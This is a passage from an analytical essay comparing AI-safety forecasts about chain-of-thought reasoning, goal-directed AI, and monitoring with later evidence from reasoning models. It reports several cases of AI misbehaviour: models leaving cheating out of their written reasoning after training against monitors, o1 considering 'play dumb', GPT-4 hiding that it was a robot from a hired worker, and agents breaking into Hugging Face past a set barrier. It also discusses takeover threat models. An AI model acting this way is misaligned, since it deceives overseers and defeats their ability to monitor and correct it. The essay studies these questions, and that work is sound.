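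Christiano would have bet that the gaps between a model's instant answers, its answers after a chain of thought and its answers with tools would keep widening. The gap between instant answers and long thought has widened. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can answer only questions that take a person a few minutes, while a reasoning model has solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Habryka had objected that models' knowledge and their instant answers to programming questions looked nothing like a series of human steps. That fairly described the models of 2023, but it didn't predict how much they would gain from time to think.

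Christiano did poorly on the second forecast. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences", probably smaller than those from training on human preferences. Habryka expected a big difference, though without great confidence. DeepSeek's results allow a fairly direct comparison, because it built several models from the same base. The base model scored 15.6 percent on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training. Conventional training, a combination of human-written examples and some reinforcement learning, produced DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.2 percent. Rewarding answers alone raised R1-Zero's score to 77.9 percent. That gain was far from marginal, although the exam suits this kind of training unusually well.

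Christiano thought models had learned chains of thought almost entirely by copying people, and that reinforcement learning had not taught them new strategies. This was reasonable when models reasoned only if someone prompted them to. R1-Zero still used human vocabulary, but training on answers changed how often and how persistently it checked its work. Christiano had also allowed that purely process-based training might not be competitive, in which case he thought developers would need to bring in outcomes with care.

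Habryka's third forecast was that models trained end to end on results would still use "superficially human-comprehensible reasoning steps", divide tasks into pieces that people understand and use tools made for people. He has been largely right about the reasoning steps so far, since most chains of thought are still text that a person can follow. This is partly because developers worked to keep them readable, as DeepSeek did with its language reward and rewritten examples. The word "superficially" is important because readable steps can leave out what drove the answer. Habryka was right to expect trouble with auditing, but he underestimated how much monitors would catch by reading the chains of thought.

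The last forecast, from Habryka, was that chains of thought would become less faithful as models improved and came to do the same reasoning internally. After DeepSeek published R1, another participant called this largely falsified, because transformers struggled to connect even two or three facts without writing anything down. The reply was that models need visible reasoning only for the hardest problems they can solve, that the reasoning for easier problems moves inside the network, and that DeepSeek's chains already contained odd things.

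By late 2026 the evidence had shifted toward Habryka's view, since models can do more and more without written reasoning. But they still reason at length in writing when a problem is hard. Christiano had expected part of this. He wrote in the same exchange that chains of thought would become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, as models learned to answer those questions in one go. He and Habryka disagreed about whether the same would happen on the hardest problems, and so far it hasn't.

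## Why writing on consequentialist AI made little use of these proposals

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how long chains of thought would stay informative, but both treated written reasoning as an important feature of language models. Written reasoning plays a much smaller part in the work of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect advanced AI to choose actions for their outcomes. Yudkowsky explained this view in a September 2021 online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would probably kill everyone.

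### Choosing actions for their results

Ngo hoped that people could build systems that understand the world better than we do but are much less inclined to act on it. He counted GPT-3 as some evidence that this was possible, since it could do a fair amount of reasoning and didn't seem to be pursuing any goals. Such a system might help solve the alignment problem before anyone built a more dangerous one.

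Yudkowsky replied that hard problems have something in common, which he described as a search. Something considers possible actions, works out what each would lead to and picks one whose result scores well. If *R*(*a*) is the result of an action *a*, and *S* gives each result a score, the search looks for an *a* that makes

*S*(*R*(*a*))

high. People do this when they plan. A cat does a simpler version when it catches mice from many different starting positions, although nobody would find the search by inspecting the cat's neurons one at a time. Part of it consists of habits that earlier failures have adjusted.

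In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky cared very little about what does the searching. He imagined a broken time machine that outputs whatever will actually lead to more paperclips. It has no thoughts, but it would still be deadly, because killing the people who built it might lead to more paperclips.

Ngo asked about a system that only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky answered that a planner without consequentialism was like "nonwet water", because a plan is a route to an outcome. If a superintelligence designs a dangerous molecular machine, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and retypes them into an email. He allowed that a planner concerned only with imaginary situations might be somewhat safer, but it would become dangerous, with no other change, if someone gave it a description of the real world.

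He also argued that training would produce this kind of search. The world is so complicated that a book of rules covering every situation would be unmanageably long, while a mind with a simple goal can work out what to do in each one. An optimiser that needs to solve many hard subproblems will probably find a general method before it finds a separate trick for each. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which also teaches it to drive blue ones. Evolution favoured ancestors who could chip flint axes and outwit rivals, and the same abilities later let humans build nuclear power stations, though they were never selected for that.

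Ngo wondered whether training could at least get a planner to spend 99 percent of its time on the problem and only 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that a system that designed molecular machines would be lethal if it spent 1 percent of its time on how to kill its operators. In his view, the share would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how to do it.

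He allowed that a system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by learning huge numbers of shallow patterns and searching widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. If a machine-checkable proof had been enough to save the world, he would have turned to that research at once. He also said his model of intelligence rules out very little in principle. Much of his concern was about what developers would build first with methods like those of 2021.

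Reasoning models bear most directly on this part of the argument. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3 relied on many memorised shallow patterns, and that simply enlarging such models would not produce AGI. He also pointed out that GPT-3, unlike MuZero, could not be run at a greater search depth. He expected the fatal system to have some setting that could be turned up to make it more dangerous.

The length of a reasoning model's chain of thought is a dial of this kind. When Yudkowsky made his remark, GPT-3's users had been posting small examples of the effect for over a year. He was right to look for a dial but missed that text could provide one. His forecast about making models larger hasn't strictly failed, because reasoning models also needed reinforcement learning.

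### Long tasks and wanting

By 2023 people were asking when those who had expected goal-directed agents would admit that language models had turned out differently. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, answered that the AI of the time was bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, and also seemed to want very little. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact, because obstacles keep appearing during a long task and a system that succeeds has to keep turning back towards its target. He called this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which doesn't require feelings. He added that what the system wants need not be what its developers trained it to do.

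Christiano objected that "want" was being used in two senses. Suppose a language model gives good advice whenever someone asks how to get X despite the latest obstacle. If a program carries out the advice and keeps asking, the combined system will pursue X persistently, so by Soares's definition it wants X. But the operator can make it pursue Y by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Christiano did expect more capable systems to want things, but because a system that earns high reward in many settings may come to want the reward, or something that usually comes with it.

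One reader thought that whether an AI has goals about the outside world depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. The language model alone might have none, while the model together with the program that keeps prompting it might have worrying ones. This resembles Yudkowsky's older point that a whole system can have properties its parts lack.

Another critic predicted that AIs would handle long tasks, such as writing novels with foreshadowing, without becoming goal-directed in general. The critic asked Soares for a prediction that would distinguish their two views. Someone replied that nobody yet knew how to measure whether a system is still "tool-like", which was their main disagreement.

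Reasoning models give both sides some support. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for right answers, and the model became much more likely to notice a failed attempt and try again, a small version of the persistence Soares described. But it applied that persistence to whatever problem the user had set. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 come closer to what Soares feared, because they got past a barrier OpenAI had set up, but the break-in doesn't show that they had a lasting goal of their own.

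Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 3* uses "wanting" to mean reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes, and makes no claim about human-style feelings. *The Road to Wanting* builds up to this definition, starting with the example of a thermostat, which keeps a house between two temperatures but will run the heater forever if its thermometer sticks.

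A digger wasp does slightly better. She drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, one wasp started the routine again, and did so forty times. A wasp from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares think a beaver can probably go further and picture how another twig would affect a leak.

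They argue that every step away from fixed routines is useful, so evolution could reach human planning gradually. A driver who has learned the map can plan new routes, unlike one who has only memorised "sharp left at the gas station". For the same reason, training should favour AIs that can plan.

MIRI's statement *The Problem* says that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". It adds that AI companies are openly trying to build systems that behave this way because such behaviour is profitable. A critic replied in *Chess bots do not have goals* that he had seen no argument that a program trained to win in a narrow domain would also try to win in the real world. He was told that the worry is about an AI as relentless in the real world as the chess program Stockfish is within the rules of chess, and that nobody fears Stockfish itself.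 The critic countered that all AI learns in fairly narrow settings, since no training environment is as complex as the world.

This dispute depends on how far abilities generalise, which readable reasoning does little to show. Someone could read a model's whole chain of thought on a mathematics problem and still not know whether the model would pursue a larger aim as persistently.

### Readable thought in *AGI Ruin*

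In *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI also publishes, Yudkowsky requires every safety method to work on the first serious try, on a system powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example of what such a system could do is destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI runs on. He says he wouldn't recommend this and uses it to indicate the level of power required. Several items on the paper's list concern how far people could rely on reading an AI's thoughts.

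In item 32, Yudkowsky writes that "Words only trace our real thoughts". Most of what happens in a human mind is never written down, so no dataset contains it. He concludes that it is hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system entirely on imitating human words. He makes an exception for a system powerful enough to contain inner intelligences that work out how people think, but he no longer counts that as imitation.

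Recent evidence supports the first part of this. According to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text in 2025, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Even after training only on correct reasoning, the model sometimes wrote invalid steps and still gave the right answer. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that rows of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. Wei's team found no benefit from dots in 2022, so the effect depends on the model and the task.

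The chain of thought still matters on long problems, because the model has to work through their steps in the text. Korbak and colleagues add that a chain of thought makes a transformer strictly more powerful in theory, but they concede that a model could in principle give the words meanings that nobody can decode.

Item 32 has held up fairly well as a claim about training. DeepSeek got a far stronger reasoner by rewarding answers than by having its model imitate rewritten chains of thought. But the base model had first learned to predict an enormous amount of human text. The item's exception for powerful imitators also makes it hard to say what would refute it. If imitation alone produced a strong system, Yudkowsky could answer that the system must contain the inner intelligences the exception describes.

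Item 32 would be wrong if it meant that words are too limited a medium for powerful reasoning, because models solve far harder problems when they can write. A mathematician's notes also leave out some of her thinking, but she would struggle without them.

In item 27 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky writes that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He adds that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Models later learned to leave their cheating out of their written reasoning, in experiments at OpenAI and by accident at Google.

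Yudkowsky had described the mechanism in more detail in September 2021, in a discussion with the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. He thought it would normally be a large step for a system to hide its thoughts, because it would have to work out that people can read them and predict how those people would react. But developers could produce the same result much more simply, by training against the bad thoughts they detect. This would remove the thoughts that would have given early warning and leave the ones they cannot detect. Something close to this happened in OpenAI's experiment three and a half years later.

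In the same discussion, Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose operators could read a record of its thoughts, including thoughts about how to make them less alarming. He expected the operators to be pleased when the alarming thoughts stopped. He also said such a record was unlikely, because it would require far more insight into an AI's thoughts than anyone had into GPT-3. Two months later MIRI offered money for stories with written thoughts, so he was willing to pay for a way to get such a record even though he didn't expect one.

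Item 27 applies only to developers who train against what they read, a practice OpenAI and Google now say they avoid.

In item 30, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot check the plans of a really powerful AI. Such an AI is useful because it knows that some series of actions leads to the desired result when people don't, so they cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything else the actions will do. If people could fully check an AI's plans in some field in advance, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field. Elsewhere on the list he gives the example of a person from the thirteenth century, who could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics that nobody had yet discovered.

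When he spoke to Ngo, Yudkowsky had already made an exception for mathematics, which seems to be a counterexample because people and programs can check proofs that nobody had managed to find. Checking a proof's steps is enough because a proof has no side effects, whereas a molecular machine goes on to do things in the world.

Monitoring a chain of thought avoids part of the difficulty because spotting a stated intention to cheat is easier than predicting the full effects of a plan. GPT-4o could catch a more advanced model cheating because the model wrote that it meant to cheat. This helps against an AI that knows it is doing something its developers would forbid. It helps much less if the AI has honestly misjudged the effects, or if only someone who understands the science could see the harm. Current systems seldom produce plans of the kind item 30 describes, so experience with reasoning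 models has not yet tested that item's claim.

Item 33 has fared worse. Yudkowsky wrote there that an AI's thoughts are "utterly alien" and would probably not translate into anything a person could follow. Most chains of thought are in ordinary language, apart from oddities like o3's. The computation inside the network may still be as alien as Yudkowsky thought, but a surprising amount of the reasoning happens outside it, in the chain of thought.

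### What they did with the proposals

These writers did not ignore Christiano and Ought. Yudkowsky prompted Christiano to give HCH its name. In the 2018 exchange published by MIRI, Yudkowsky said he was excited by Christiano's thinking, although he didn't believe the method worked as it stood. He recommended that Christiano get as much money as he could use, and wished that Christiano knew how to use more.

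His excitement came from what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can easily test whether a program does that, and reward the AI for it, but they cannot easily test whether it does only that. The program might also switch the computer's memory in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals.

An exact imitation of a person avoids this, because it does only what the person would do. Yudkowsky thought this was a real way around the usual failures of reinforcement learning, and he called any idea that squarely attacks even one difficulty of alignment a large and unusual accomplishment. But he worried about inexact imitation. A copy of Christiano that was exactly like him but five IQ points less intelligent would probably be safe, while a copy that merely fooled human judges could hide anything the judges couldn't notice. He also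 thought that exact imitation takes more ability than doing the task well. For example, it is harder to write a Go program that a scholar couldn't tell apart from the old master Shusaku than to write one that beats him.

Christiano agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation. He planned to have a smarter overseer inspect each new model for hidden aims, using access to some of the model's internal workings. He accepted that most of the difficulties Yudkowsky raised were real but thought other approaches faced them too.

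Three years later, MIRI began the Visible Thoughts Project, its own attempt to get an AI to think in readable steps. So by the end of 2021, Yudkowsky and Soares had considered both the tree of workers and the single written stream of thought, and had put MIRI's money into the second.

### Why the ideas stayed out of the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares engaged with the proposals, but their account of how dangerous AI would work barely changed. None of the writings above gives a reason, so any explanation is an inference from what they said about other things.

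One likely reason is that the argument doesn't depend on the medium of thought. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the danger lies in the work a system is trying to do, however it gets done, and that would include planning in clear English. When people suggested that a system which only predicts text might safely do what was needed, he answered that they would be getting general abilities by predicting text about deep reasoning, and that this "doesn't actually help". But the medium affects whether people get a warning, as Yudkowsky knew, since he had worked out for Tallinn how an AI might move from plotting openly to hiding its plots. Indifference to the medium therefore explains why readable reasoning is missing from the core argument, but not why his more practical writing gives it so little room.

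Item 32 suggests another explanation, that these writers regarded words as a surface layer and expected little from them. MIRI's offer of more than a million dollars for written thoughts counts against a strong version of this, as does Soares's view that training on them would plausibly make models more capable. A weaker version is credible. Someone who thinks that words contain only part of human thinking will doubt that a system can become superhuman by copying them. They may then also pay less attention to what models can do with words as a tool, though this is conjecture.

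The best-documented explanation is that Yudkowsky evaluated the proposals as safety schemes. His 2018 critique ends with a list of what he would have to believe before taking a practical interest in the method. The imitations would have to keep the goodness of the people they copied, and together they would have to be capable of one decisive act. Someone would also have to find a way to trust the AI doing the imitating, using perhaps 20 times the computing and certainly nowhere near a million times. The list doesn't include whether companies might build something similar for commercial reasons, and Christiano's proposal gave no reason to ask.

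An earlier conversation between the two men, in 2017, shows what this focus left out. Christiano wrote that the most important general kind of amplification is to "think longer", and that breaking a question into pieces is a relatively easy case. That remark anticipated reasoning models better than most of what he published about trees. But the two mostly discussed whether any powerful learned system would contain something hostile, and what thinking longer would look like in practice was a side issue. Yudkowsky thought that a hostile superintelligence anywhere inside the system would almost certainly defeat its users. Christiano agreed about arbitrarily powerful systems, but expected people to build up gradually, using an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 to help align one with an IQ of 200.

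However, Yudkowsky also questioned what a tree of workers could do, not just whether it would be safe. He doubted that workers with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day could invent the wheel. Results on dividing up hard problems have partly supported him, but they don't apply to a single long text in which the thinker keeps everything in view.

He may also have seen little point in planning for a world full of amplified humans because he expected training on outcomes to win. In 2018 he described one team that writes a test for X and applies reinforcement learning to it, and a second team that also wants to exclude every hidden Y and must first solve new basic problems. He thought difficulties of this kind could easily add two years to a careful project. DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero was close to the first team's.

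But a writer could expect training on outcomes to win and still pay attention to readable text. In 2023, Habryka expected both end-to-end training and steps that people could at least superficially understand. To have a reason to ignore the text, a writer would also have to believe that training on outcomes removes or bypasses the readable steps. Ought believed this, and item 33 suggests that Yudkowsky did too, but he never connected the two points in these texts.

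MIRI and Christiano also had different research aims. MIRI's older programme studied idealised reasoners through problems such as how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In a public discussion of that programme, Christiano pointed out that both groups were breaking thought into steps. MIRI wanted steps that a programmer could describe explicitly and run on a chip, such as one logical deduction or one adjustment of a probability, while he wanted steps that a person could carry out. He believed solving MIRI's problem would also solve his, but another participant doubted this.

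In 2018 Christiano said that work on decision theory and similar topics looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He thought it would solve them mainly if the people doing it planned to avoid large-scale machine learning. A group that hoped for transparent designs had less reason to study what opaque networks might write down. This explains MIRI's focus before about 2020 better than its focus afterwards, when the Visible Thoughts Project relied on an ordinary language model.

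Yudkowsky partly explained why his public writing covers what it does. He told Ngo that he has one view of intelligence, and that what he argues about depends on which points other people resist. If different people had been running the discussion, he said, he would have been explaining different things. For the same reason, he asked readers not to present any of his replies as his main argument. Few people he argued with denied that an AI might think in words, so he had little reason to discuss it.

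He also said he was reluctant to speculate in print about what was missing from GPT-3 or how to build AGI, and that other clever people would keep quiet too. MIRI had been privately trying out written thoughts that summer. These writers may therefore have expected more than they published, but crediting them with a private forecast of reasoning models would be conjecture. When Soares announced the project, he expected only a modest gain in capability.

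### Reading an AI's English

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss chains of thought directly in *But some AIs partly think in English*, another page of their book's supplement. On whether this helps, they answer, "Not as much as you might hope". They do find it useful that AIs reason in English, because people can see warning signs. They cite o1 writing to itself, "Perhaps the best approach is to play dumb", and GPT-4 reminding itself not to reveal that it was a robot while it tried to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. But they think companies have mostly responded to such signs with a little more training and then moved on.

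They also object that a model can have deceptive thoughts that never appear in its written reasoning, and that training against bad thoughts teaches it to hide them. Both objections are sound within limits, though the first applies less to problems that are too long for a model to solve internally.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine the strictest possible monitoring, in which engineers freeze every AI they catch in a suspicious thought. They argue that the AIs that got through would still probably be unfriendly, because it is much easier to make a powerful AI that looks obedient than one that is. This extends item 27 from training to selection. It is a good objection to filtering as a way to produce a trustworthy AI, but a weaker one to reading an AI's reasoning to stop a particular break-in, which is the main purpose of OpenAI's monitoring system.

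They expect AIs' thoughts to become harder to read as the systems get smarter. The AIs might develop a private shorthand, though the abbreviations in DeepSeek's V3.2 are probably not the start of one. The ideas may also be beyond the reader. They ask how well a scientist in the year 1100 could have decoded notes written by Einstein.

In their most interesting case, an AI might write in clear, ordinary language, concealing nothing, that it will describe its situation with certain parameters, apply certain measures and take whichever action scores highest. If that action involved deceiving the operators, the reasoning might never include the words "lie" or "cheat", and a monitor would have to work out for itself what the action would do. This is the problem in item 30 again, and Lanham's reader had made much the same objection in 2022 with the power station. Reading the reasoning is most useful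 when the AI has described its plan in terms that a person would object to.

*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* puts more weight on how unexpected the readable text was. For years each more capable model had been harder to understand than the last. Then models began to improve by thinking longer, which meant writing more, and their reasoning became visible almost by accident. Andresen calls this "cosmically lucky". If so, Yudkowsky and Soares were among many who left it out of their theories, although Christiano's remark about thinking longer and the experiments of GPT-3's users show that parts of it could have been noticed.

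In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo to keep an open mind for surprises, because he thought the last hope was that the future would differ from what his own model predicted. He also warned against counting on any particular surprise. Readable reasoning was a helpful surprise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fade, and OpenAI's finding that more capable models are harder to monitor gives that view some support.
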